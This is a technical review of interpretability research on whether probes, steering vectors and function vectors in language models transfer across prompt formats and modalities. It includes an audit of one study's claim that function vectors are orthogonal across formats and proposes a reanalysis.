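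A short calculation relates the AUROC to the cosine. Let **w** be the classifier's direction from format A, **v** the true difference between the class means in format B, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance within each class in format B. The distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations, is

$$d'_{A \to B} = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma_B \mathbf{w}}}$$

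If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances in the two classes, the AUROC is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the variance is also the same in every dimension, *d′* is the cosine between **w** and **v** times the class separation ρ in format B. The table uses ρ = 5, as in the earlier weak contrast, and ρ = 33, about what Varshney measured for harmful and harmless prompts at layer 12.

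| Cosine between **w** and **v** | AUROC when ρ = 5 | AUROC when ρ = 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

When the classes are well separated, a cosine of 0.10 is enough for almost perfect classification in the other format, but chance similarity also looks like transfer. Varshney's model has 1,536 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and **v** has a standard deviation of 0.026. A random direction with a cosine one standard deviation above zero would reach an AUROC of 0.72 at layer 12, so the comparison with classifiers for other concepts is necessary.

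If the classifier beats that baseline, its direction carries information about the concept in both formats. The information may still come from a shared confound such as vocabulary or prompt length, and the model may not use it to produce its answers.

A vector may fail to transfer for reasons other than the lack of a shared representation. The classifier may be weak because it had too few training prompts, or because the model can't do the task in the first format. The layer may be wrong for one of the formats. If a classifier trained on the second format also does badly there, the test provides no evidence about transfer. Training can also miss a shared component because it doesn't favour features that work in both formats. The classifier may instead rely on a format-specific feature that separates its training examples more cleanly.

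### Steering in another format

Steering tests whether the vector changes what the model does:

1. Extract a vector from open-ended prompts and check that it steers the model on new open-ended prompts.
2. Add it to the hidden states of multiple-choice prompts, trying several layers and strengths. Choose the best combination on one set of prompts and report results on another.
3. Measure the change in the probability of the option that expresses the concept, with the letters balanced.
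4. Do the same with the multiple-choice vector and with open-ended vectors for other concepts, rescaled to the same length.
5. Repeat the test from multiple-choice to open-ended prompts.

Zeng and colleagues summarise the result as recovery, the effect of the transferred vector divided by the effect of a vector extracted from the target format (the native vector). Zero means no transfer, and 1 means the transferred vector works as well as the native one. A recovery above 1 may just mean that the native vector is poor, so researchers should also report the two effects separately.

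If steering succeeds, the later layers can turn the added direction into the intended behaviour in the second format, but the model may not produce that direction on its own in that format. Nadaf cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which steering worked through dormant pathways that were disconnected from where the information seemed to be.

A vector can also transfer something associated with a concept instead of the concept itself. Zeng and colleagues extracted a vector for formal versus colloquial language from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it during image generation changed the clothing and interior design in the pictures. A vector for English versus French produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters. These effects are interpretable, but they are only associated with the language differences used to extract the vectors. A test of an antonym vector should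 therefore count only correct antonyms, not any related change.

Using the wrong strength is a common reason that transfer fails. A vector has a smaller relative effect on a hidden state with a large norm than on one with a small norm, so a strength that works in one format may be too low in another. Zeng and colleagues needed larger strengths for transferred vectors than for native ones, and increased them until the text became incoherent or the images broke down. Copying strengths between models is even less reliable. Nadaf's vectors had average norms of about 280 in Gemma models and 10 to 13 in Mistral models.

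Vectors also commonly fail to transfer because they work poorly even in their own template. With the antonym vector that Nadaf extracted using the template "Given the word {X}, the antonym is", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 92% of new prompts in that template. With the vector from "{X} has the opposite meaning of", it correctly answered only 10% of new prompts in that vector's own template. If the second vector also failed in another template, the change of template would probably not be the cause. Across the six models, a vector's accuracy in its own template correlated with its accuracy in others at 0.80 to 0.93.

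Good separation between the training classes is one sign that a source vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's 2025 master's thesis, measured this separation as *d′* along the difference-of-means vector for 36 behaviours. Behaviours with a higher *d′* were easier to steer, and fewer of their test prompts moved in the wrong direction.

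### Patching activations across formats

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Unlike steering, it uses values that the model itself produced, so there is no strength to choose. A test for antonyms could work as follows:

1. Run the model on an open-ended antonym prompt and save the hidden state at the last token, or the outputs of selected attention heads.
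2. Run it on a multiple-choice prompt whose examples show synonyms, and whose final options include both a synonym and an antonym of the query.
3. During this second run, overwrite the corresponding activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how much probability moves from the synonym's letter to the antonym's letter.
5. Compare this with patches from multiple-choice antonym prompts and from open-ended prompts for a third relation.

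Success would mean that the open-ended activation contains the relation in a form the model can use for a lettered question. The model could not have copied the answer from the open-ended prompt, because that prompt has no lettered options.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Overwriting a whole hidden state also replaces information about the format and the query, so the model might answer with a word and score zero even though the relation transferred. Averaging the saved activation over many prompts removes most of the information about any one query. Patching only selected heads leaves more of the second run intact, and the worked audit tests function vectors this way. The patch may also come too late if the model has already chosen an option by the last token. Even an earlier patch leaves the synonym examples in the prompt, and later layers can still attend to them.

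Nadaf used patching, swapping hidden states between a run steered with a vector from the prompt's own template and a run steered with a vector from another template. For antonyms, plurals, past tenses and first letters, the patched runs answered every test item correctly at some layer in at least three of the six models. For English–Spanish translation in the base Llama model, they answered no items correctly at any layer, even though ordinary steering across templates reached 66% accuracy on the same task and model. Patching can therefore fail completely even when a vector from one template successfully steers the model in another.

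### Where cosine hardly predicted transfer

The largest transfer study, by Nadaf, found almost no relation between cosine similarity and transfer. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each of 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and plurals. For antonyms, the templates ranged from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf tested each template's vector in the seven other templates for the same task, which gave 672 ordered pairs per model, or 4,032 across the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

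Nadaf calls these function vectors, but computed them as differences of means. For each template, Nadaf subtracted the average hidden state for 15 bare prompts from the average for the same prompts preceded by five solved examples. Each accuracy below is for the best layer and strength in the base Llama model.

| Task | Accuracy in the vector's own template | Average accuracy in other templates |
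|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 74% | 74% |
| Plural | 85% | 89% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% |
| English–Spanish | 83% | 66% |

Transfer was no better between templates of the same style, such as two questions, than between templates of different styles.

Across all tasks, the correlation between cosine and transfer accuracy ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, depending on the model. The task alone explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variance in accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Many similar vectors also failed to transfer. Of the comparisons with a cosine above 0.80, between 35% and 78% had an accuracy below 40%.

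These failures are weaker evidence against cosine than they first appear, partly because the 40% threshold is the same for easy and hard tasks. In the base Llama model, vectors for the typical colour of an object averaged 35.7% in their own template and 36.5% in others, so many pairs could count as failures even though the vectors worked no worse in other templates. The counts also appear to include 16 to 21 layers for each pair of templates, and a vector at a poorly chosen layer may not work even in its own template.

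Nadaf's templates also produced too narrow a range of cosines to test what happens near zero. The published counts imply that 59% to 90% of the comparisons in each model had a cosine above 0.80. When cosine varies so little, it can't explain much of the variance in accuracy, even if a large change in cosine would matter. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the regression coefficient for cosine was 0.235, so if the relation were linear, a drop in cosine from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower accuracy by 19 percentage points. The high cosines may result from the extraction method, because every vector contains the difference between having worked examples and having none.

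Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers a wider range of cosines. It compares seven kinds of training prompt on 36 binary-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts differ in whether they contain an instruction, five worked examples and the answer. For each dataset and kind of prompt, Braun built a vector from 250 training items and tested it on 500 others.

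Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise explains little of this spread, because resampling 200 or more items for the same kind of prompt gave cosines above 0.99. Although the vectors pointed in different directions, every kind had a positive average steering effect, and none was consistently best. Datasets that were easy to steer with one kind of vector were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations exceeded 0.8.

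This is good evidence that vectors with low cosines can have similar average effects, but they may not work in the same way. Some behaviours could be easy to steer with almost any reasonable vector, which would produce the same correlations across datasets. On individual test items, the effects of different vectors agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. Each kind of vector moved 29% to 43% of the items in the wrong direction. All the tests used one prompt format, with answers such as "A" or "Yes", so they don't cover transfer to open-ended answers.

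### Where similar vectors transferred better

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian and colleagues, 2025), a study of truthfulness probes, found a much clearer relation. It used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, it trained a logistic regression probe to detect whether the model's answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of the answer, then measured the probe's AUROC on the other six.

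Over the 42 ordered pairs of datasets, the correlation between cosine and relative AUROC was 0.59, so cosine accounted for 35% of the variance. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Most other pairs had cosines below 0.5 and transferred poorly. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a shift in the scores can't explain the failures. But the 42 pairs come from only seven probes, so they are not independent, and the published *p*-value of 0.00004 overstates how certain the correlation is.

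In the same study, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the probes trained for each one, which complicates the study's conclusion. One direction can therefore classify answers in all seven, even though the separate probes were far from parallel. That direction could be a truth signal common to all the datasets, which training on one dataset missed, or a sum of separate signals, each useful in its own dataset.

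Two further results suggest that the signals are separate. First, adding the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything. If seven vectors of equal length are orthogonal, their sum has a cosine of 0.38 with each of them, which can be enough for good classification. Second, the best combination of six probes was still worse on the remaining dataset than that dataset's own probe. Evidence of a shared representation therefore requires a classifier to work in a format it was not trained on, because a classifier trained on two formats can work in both by combining separate signals.

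Zeng and colleagues found a weaker relation for steering between text and images. They tested eight concepts in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both. For each concept, they built one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They added each vector while the model generated text or images from 20 new prompts. Another model judged whether the steered output showed more of the intended concept than the unsteered output.

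In the middle layers of UniAR, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect of text vectors on text. Across 63 combinations of model, concept and range of layers, cosine similarity and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.38 and an ordinary correlation of 0.22. For transfer from text to images in UniAR, the rank correlation was 0.76.

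Some text vectors worked on images despite having almost no similarity to the image vectors. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for size and distance had cosines around zero, yet text vectors for both concepts recovered over 80% of the native effect on images in at least one range of layers. In Emu3.5, where most cosines were close to zero, text vectors steered images slightly better than image vectors did, recovering 110% of the native effect on average. But image vectors were weak in that model, scoring 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 in its middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR.

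Transfer can also work in only one direction, which cosine similarity cannot predict because it is the same in both directions. Averaged over the three models, text vectors for size had a recovery of 1.12 on images, while image vectors for size had a recovery of only 0.32 on text.

### Vectors from examples and from instructions

Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from worked examples and from written instructions, and the two kinds of vector shared few attention heads. This raises the question of whether two vectors can both work while coming mostly from different parts of the model. Instruction vectors raised average accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They were much less effective on prompts with ten scrambled examples, which the team had used to select the heads for the example vectors.

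Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. Part of the benefit probably comes from adding a longer vector, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases. The two vectors could also carry complementary information, but testing for this fairly would require keeping the total length of the added vector fixed.

Davidson and colleagues also mixed the two methods, choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other kind. Accuracy usually fell less when they combined heads chosen using instructions with outputs from worked examples than when they did the reverse. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to carry task information even when the prompt contains only examples. Even when two function vectors are built from mostly different heads, those heads may not be specific to one kind of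 prompt.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The studies differ in what they compared, how they built the vectors and how widely the cosines varied.

| Study | What differed between prompts | Type of vector | Cosines | Relation between cosine and transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Wording of the template | Difference of means | Mostly above 0.80 | Almost none |
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | Instruction, examples and presence of the answer | Difference of means | 0.07 to 0.86 | Similar average effects at all cosines |
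| *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* | Dataset and subject matter | Logistic regression | Mostly below 0.5 | Correlation of 0.59 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Text or images | Difference of means | About 0 to 0.60 | Rank correlation of 0.38 |

The type of test may be the most important difference, because for classifiers some relation between cosine and transfer follows from the mathematics. Suppose that both classes in format B are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma_B$, and that $\mathbf{w}_B$ is the best linear classifier there. Substituting it into the formula for *d′* gives

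$$\frac{d'_{A \to B}}{d'_{B \to B}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma_B \mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma_B \mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top \Sigma_B \mathbf{w}_B}}$$

The right-hand side is the cosine between the two classifiers, with the inner product weighted by $\Sigma_B$. A classifier with a weighted cosine of 0.3 separates the classes 0.3 times as well as the native one. The ordinary cosine only approximates the weighted one, which could explain why *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found a moderate correlation between similarity and transfer. This correlation would arise whatever had made the classifiers differ, although the paper describes low similarity as the cause of poor transfer. No such formula exists for steering, because the later layers determine its effect.

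A relation between cosine similarity and transfer is also easier to detect in studies with larger format changes, because they have more low cosines and more failed transfers. Rewording a question changes much less than switching from text to images or from general knowledge to arithmetic. Nadaf's result applies to vectors that are already similar, so it doesn't show whether cosines near zero predict failure.

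The range of tasks has the opposite effect in Nadaf's data. Pooling 12 tasks mixes the effect of similarity with large differences in difficulty. The word-reversal task, for example, had some of the most similar vectors but near-zero accuracy in most models, even in the vector's own template. Within single tasks, the correlation between cosine and transfer varied from −0.51 to 0.59, so pooling is not the whole explanation. The −0.51 comes from a task the model could hardly do, where differences in accuracy were mostly noise.

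One experiment could separate these explanations by testing both classifiers and steering at the same layers and on the same tasks, with formats ranging from slightly reworded questions to lettered options. Each result would need a native vector for comparison and vectors for other concepts as a baseline. If cosine predicted classifier transfer but not steering, the later layers would be the likely reason. If it predicted both over the full range of formats but neither among the reworded questions, the narrow range of cosines in Nadaf's study would be the better explanation.

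## A worked audit: function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

The clearest published case of near-zero cosines between function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts comes from two papers by Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson. They first reported the result in 2025 and presented a larger study, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, at ICLR in 2026. They conclude that language models have abstract representations of concepts, but in different attention heads from those that make up function vectors. Their results support the claim that these representations exist better than the claim that they are in different heads. The function vectors contain such a large component common to all prompts of one format that the cosine would have been near zero even if both formats shared a representation of the concept.

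### Concepts, formats and models

The 2026 study uses the 1,050 prompts described earlier, which express seven word relations in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. The models are Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

Opiełka and colleagues changed the original function-vector recipe in two ways. They averaged each head's causal effect over all three formats, whereas Todd and colleagues had used only open-ended English. For the similarity analysis, they computed a separate vector for each prompt by adding the raw outputs of the best heads. They used one to five heads, depending on the model. In Llama 8B they used only one, so the "function vector" is that head's output.

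They then chose a second set of heads by concept score, which measures how well a head's outputs group prompts by concept. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector, but that term generally has a broader meaning, so "similarity-selected vector" is clearer.

The 2025 paper used the two Llama models and three of the seven relations, plus the list relations "previous" and "next". Its function vectors were built from 20 attention heads in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

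### Grouping by format and grouping by concept

The three prompt formats are English open-ended, French open-ended and multiple-choice, and the first two count as the same question type. In Llama 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average cosine of 0.90, while those for the same concept from different question types were nearly orthogonal. The similarity-selected vectors grouped by concept across all three formats, but also had an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type. In the earlier study, Opiełka and colleagues found that similarity-selected vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 across question types.

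The top 20 heads by causal effect were almost entirely different from the top 20 by concept score. The two sets had no heads in common in Llama 70B and one to four in common in the other three models. The separation was less complete among the top 100 heads, where the overlap was 6 in Llama 70B, 28 in Llama 8B, 39 in Qwen 7B and 13 in Qwen 72B. That is about three to seven times as many as two random sets would share. Both kinds of head lie mostly in the same layers, which could explain the extra overlap.

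Some concepts produced no such heads. In the 2025 study, the highest concept score was 0.75 for the verbal relations but no more than 0.16 for "previous" and "next", even though Llama 70B answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly. According to the paper, this suggests that the model has a poor abstract representation of these relations or none at all, although the method could have missed a nonlinear one.

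### Steering results

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts that mix three examples of one concept with two of English–French translation. The models tend to continue with a translation, and a successful vector moves them towards the other concept. For the query "salty", Llama 70B initially gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained most for this query with the antonym vector from each format, for both function vectors and similarity-selected vectors.

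| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Similarity-selected vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Across concepts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from open-ended English prompts, the format used in the test. Similarity-selected vectors had smaller effects but depended less on the source format. Their effect also matched the language of the prompt. When the examples mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish–English translations, similarity-selected vectors extracted from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms.

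In the 2025 study, when the prompt contained only a query, similarity-selected vectors reached 14% accuracy in Llama 8B and 2% in Llama 70B, compared with 50% and 58% for function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues propose that function vectors can start a task, while similarity-selected vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already suggests.

Some of the evidence for consistency across formats is weaker than it looks. One measure was the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities after steering with vectors from two formats, which is lower when the probabilities are more alike. Similarity-selected vectors scored lower, but two vectors with no effect would score zero, so the smaller effects of the similarity-selected vectors could account for part of the difference. The result also depends on the setup. In the 2025 study, vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost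 no effect, whichever method selected the heads.

The steering results also show that similar vectors can have different effects. Function vectors from English and French prompts belong to the group with an average cosine of 0.90, but steering with one favoured an English word, while steering with the other favoured the beginnings of French words.

### The inference from orthogonality

In an appendix, Opiełka and colleagues consider whether function vectors carry both an abstract concept and information about the format. They argue that, under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept shared by both formats should occupy the same linear subspace in each, and cosine similarity would detect it. Because the cosines are near zero, they infer that any abstract concept in these heads is not linearly accessible in a format-invariant way. In their view, the heads represent something like "antonym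 in MC [multiple-choice] format".

They make this claim about a few heads, not the whole model. They also accept that function vectors carry abstract task information, because the vectors group by concept within a format and some of the heads have causal effects across formats.

The inference from linear access to a noticeable cosine is doubtful, because a linear classifier can give zero weight to any component that doesn't help it. In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the first coordinate gives the concept in both formats, but the vectors have a cosine of only 0.10.

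### How little room the format mean leaves

Function vectors keep the format mean, the part that all prompts of one question type have in common, and the published average of 0.90 gives an idea of its size. Let *g* be the share of a vector's squared length that comes from the format mean, *c* the share that comes from the concept, and *e* the share specific to the single prompt. If these parts are at right angles, the cosine between two vectors of the same question type is *g* for different concepts and *g* + *c* for the same concept. About one pair in seven shares a concept, so

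$$g + \frac{c}{7} = 0.90, \qquad g + c + e = 1$$

Since *e* can't be negative, *c* is at most 7/60, or about 0.12. If the two format means are orthogonal, then 0.12 is the highest possible cosine between function vectors for the same concept in different formats, even if the concept component is identical in both. The near-zero cosines therefore mostly reflect the orthogonality of the format means and are weak evidence about the concept.

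For similarity-selected vectors, the same calculation with 0.55 in place of 0.90 gives a maximum concept share of 0.53. These vectors could therefore have had a high cosine across formats, unlike the function vectors.

Another study suggests that raw sums contain a baseline unrelated to the task. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) estimated each head's average output at a colon in ordinary text and subtracted it from the head's average output on task prompts ending in a colon. With heads selected by causal effect in Gemma-2-2B, the subtraction raised accuracy on bare queries from 57% to 82% for antonyms and from 47% to 87% for past tenses. With heads selected by a different method, it made no difference or lowered accuracy. The average for a colon is also not the same as the mean of a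 prompt format. Still, the result shows that a large constant part can make a function vector work worse without removing any task information.

### Controls that the studies ran

The need to produce an answer letter can't fully explain the orthogonality. Opiełka and colleagues tested Llama 70B with multiple-choice prompts that list the options without letters and require the chosen word, and the function vectors from multiple-choice prompts still grouped by format. The formats also differ in other ways, including that multiple-choice prompts list options and let the model copy its answer from the prompt. The 2025 study found that the heads in function vectors were especially sensitive to whether the answer had to come from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge.

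The number of examples is not the main reason for the separation either. It differed between the formats in the 2026 study, but the earlier study used five examples in both and found the same separation.

A third control tested whether heads that matter only for multiple-choice questions dominated the sum. In Llama 70B, Opiełka and colleagues found three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and six that did so only for multiple-choice. The outputs of the three common heads grouped by concept among multiple-choice prompts but were still nearly orthogonal between the question types. This rules out the multiple-choice heads as the cause, but not the format mean, because the common heads' outputs were also raw and the researchers note that different concepts looked very similar within the multiple-choice format.

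Davidson and colleagues compared heads that mattered for both worked examples and written instructions, and found that these heads' outputs for the two kinds of prompt were more similar in later layers. A sum over several layers could hide such a pattern, so it may help to compare shared heads one at a time.

The last control was activation patching across formats. The team took a head's average output from intact prompts in one format and inserted it into prompts in another format that had scrambled examples. The table gives the largest effect that any single head in Llama 70B had on the probability of the correct answer.

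| Source of the output | Prompt that received it | Largest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 |

In each pair of formats, the five most effective heads included one to four of the original top five function-vector heads and none of the top similarity-selected heads. Opiełka and colleagues take this as evidence that function-vector heads drive task performance in every format.

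The effects on open-ended prompts are hard to explain if each format uses an unrelated code. In both English and French, outputs from multiple-choice prompts had slightly more than half the effect of outputs from open-ended prompts in the other language. Later layers could evidently use the multiple-choice outputs to produce a word. But the effect may not have come from the concept. In the paper's example of a scrambled prompt, the inputs no longer match the answers, but the answers remain, so the prompt still shows what kind of word to produce. A general signal to follow the examples might be enough to raise the probability of the correct answer. Patching in outputs from a different concept would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

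The tiny effects on multiple-choice prompts are also ambiguous. Open-ended outputs may lack something that multiple-choice questions require. But the effects could also be tiny because the model had already selected an option before the last token, or because it could pick the right option by topic despite the scrambled examples. The published comparison does not include the effect of patching from one multiple-choice prompt into another. If that effect were also about 0.02, the low values would reflect how little patching any single head changes the model's output on these prompts.

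### Controls that the papers did not report

Neither paper reports the cosines between function vectors after subtracting each format's mean. This is the most important omission because, under the assumptions above, the format mean makes up at least 88% of the vectors' squared length.

The paper also doesn't report average cosines for same-concept and different-concept pairs across question types. The similarity matrices contain both sets of pairs, but readers can't reliably distinguish 0.07 from 0 on a colour scale that runs from 0 to 1. The concept scores for function vectors can't replace these averages because they also include pairs from the same format.

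The papers also don't report split-half cosines, but we can partly assess the effect of sampling noise from the published numbers. If prompt-specific variation makes up at most 10% of the squared length of a vector from one prompt, averaging 50 prompts reduces it to about 0.2%. Sampling noise therefore can't explain near-zero cosines between averaged raw vectors. It could still matter after centring, when only the concept component and the noise remain. If the concept component makes up 1% of the squared length, an average over 50 prompts would have a reliability of about 0.85, but at 0.2% the reliability would be only 0.50.

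Vectors can group visibly by concept even when their directions are poorly estimated. When Scherbakov and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors from eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. But two vectors for the same concept, built from separate sets of eight stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47.

Finally, Opiełka and colleagues scored the heads on the same 1,050 prompts that they used to show how the resulting vectors grouped, and they mention no held-out prompts for this analysis. This doesn't affect the orthogonality of function vectors, because they chose those heads by causal effect. But the concept score is higher for heads that group prompts by concept, so heads chosen by that score should be expected to group the same prompts that way. The steering results are better evidence for the heads chosen by concept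 score because they come from new prompts.

The selection also penalises heads with a large format mean. In the idealised example from the section on matched and mismatched pairs, a strong format effect halved the concept score of a head that represented the concepts identically in both formats. A function-vector head could contain a shared concept and still rank far below the similarity-selected heads, so the small overlap between the two sets is weak evidence that function-vector heads lack the concept.

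A later study also complicates the claim that similarity-selected heads don't drive performance. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used sequence puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. In all 17 models, removing heads in order of concept score reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads. The extra loss peaked at 20.7 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for function-vector heads. This shows that a ranking by concept score can pick out heads that contribute to performance. It doesn't show that the top few heads in that ranking matter, because the 20.7-point peak came only after about a fifth of all heads had been removed, and the random heads were not from the same layers.

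### Invariance, equivariance and two readings

Opiełka and colleagues describe the contrast between their two kinds of vector as equivariance versus invariance. An invariant representation meets the condition $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ from the first section. An equivariant one changes with the format in a systematic way:

$$f(t(x)) = T(f(x))$$

Here *t* changes the prompt format, and *T* is a corresponding change in the representation that is the same for every concept. The paper uses the terms informally to describe the steering results, where the source format affects the output much more for function vectors than for similarity-selected vectors.

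The formal definition helps separate two interpretations of the orthogonality. In the first, function-vector heads encode the task differently in each format, so the "antonym" components from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are unrelated. This is close to the paper's own interpretation. In the second, both formats have the same antonym component, but the vectors look unrelated because each also contains a much larger mean that differs between formats. *T* then adds a constant, and subtracting each format's mean would make the vectors for each concept match.

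The steering results fit both readings. In Llama 70B, the team added ten times the multiple-choice function vector. If that vector consists mostly of its format mean, this mostly adds the format mean, and the bracket could then take so much of the probability that a concept component has no visible effect. The effects of multiple-choice outputs on open-ended prompts are some evidence for the second reading, but establishing it would require a patch from another concept.

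*T* could also be a rotation. Each concept's two vectors would then remain nearly orthogonal even after centring, but the similarities among the seven concepts would be the same in both formats. Anyone estimating *T* from data would need to test it on new concepts, because some linear map will fit almost any seven pairs of vectors.

### The reanalysis that would separate the readings

The existing 1,050 prompts are enough for a first test of a shared component. It would use the function-vector heads, including the three common ones separately:

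1. Divide the word pairs into two halves, using the same division in every format, and discard prompts that mix the halves.
2. Average the head outputs for each concept, format and half, then subtract each format's mean over the seven concepts.
3. Compute the cosines between open-ended and multiple-choice vectors from opposite halves, and compare same-concept pairs with different-concept pairs.
4. Reorder the concept labels in all 5,040 ways to test the difference, and use the split-half cosines to estimate the ceiling.
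5. Repeat the comparison between English and French open-ended prompts, where the 2025 study found that function vectors do group by concept.

The last step checks that the method can find a shared component. The predictions below assume that the format mean makes up 89% of each single-prompt vector's squared length, the concept 7% and prompt-specific variation 4%. They also assume orthogonal concept components and 50 prompts per average.

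| | Raw cosine, same concept | Raw cosine, different concepts | Centred cosine, same concept | Centred cosine, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-bound code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared component under a format mean | 0.07 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.16 |

The raw cosines differ by only 0.07 between the readings, while the centred ones span almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Real results would probably lie in between, since each concept component could be partly shared and partly specific to the format.

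The null distribution is wider than it would be for vectors spread over the full space, because these vectors come from very few heads. A head in these Llama models outputs at most 128 independent numbers, so the sum of five heads occupies at most 640 of Llama 70B's 8,192 dimensions. The standard deviation of a chance cosine is then at least 0.04, compared with 0.011 for the full space. For the single head in Llama 8B, it is at least 0.09.

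If the centred cosines for the same concept were no higher than those for different concepts, and the English–French comparison worked, the format-bound reading would be much stronger. The next step would be to check for a rotation by correlating the similarities among concepts in one format with those in the other. Pinier and colleagues did something similar for individual puzzles. They found an average correlation of 0.40 between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts in 73 heads of Llama 70B selected by similarity, but did not report this correlation for function-vector heads. Their prompts would suit such a test because both formats contain three examples, end in "Answer:" and require the answer itself instead of a letter.

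If the centred cosines were clearly higher for the same concept than for different concepts, the function-vector heads would contain a linearly accessible concept component common to both formats, contrary to the inference in the appendix. The cosines would not show whether the model uses that component. To test that, one could steer open-ended prompts with the centred multiple-choice vectors and compare the effect of each concept's vector with the effects of the other six.
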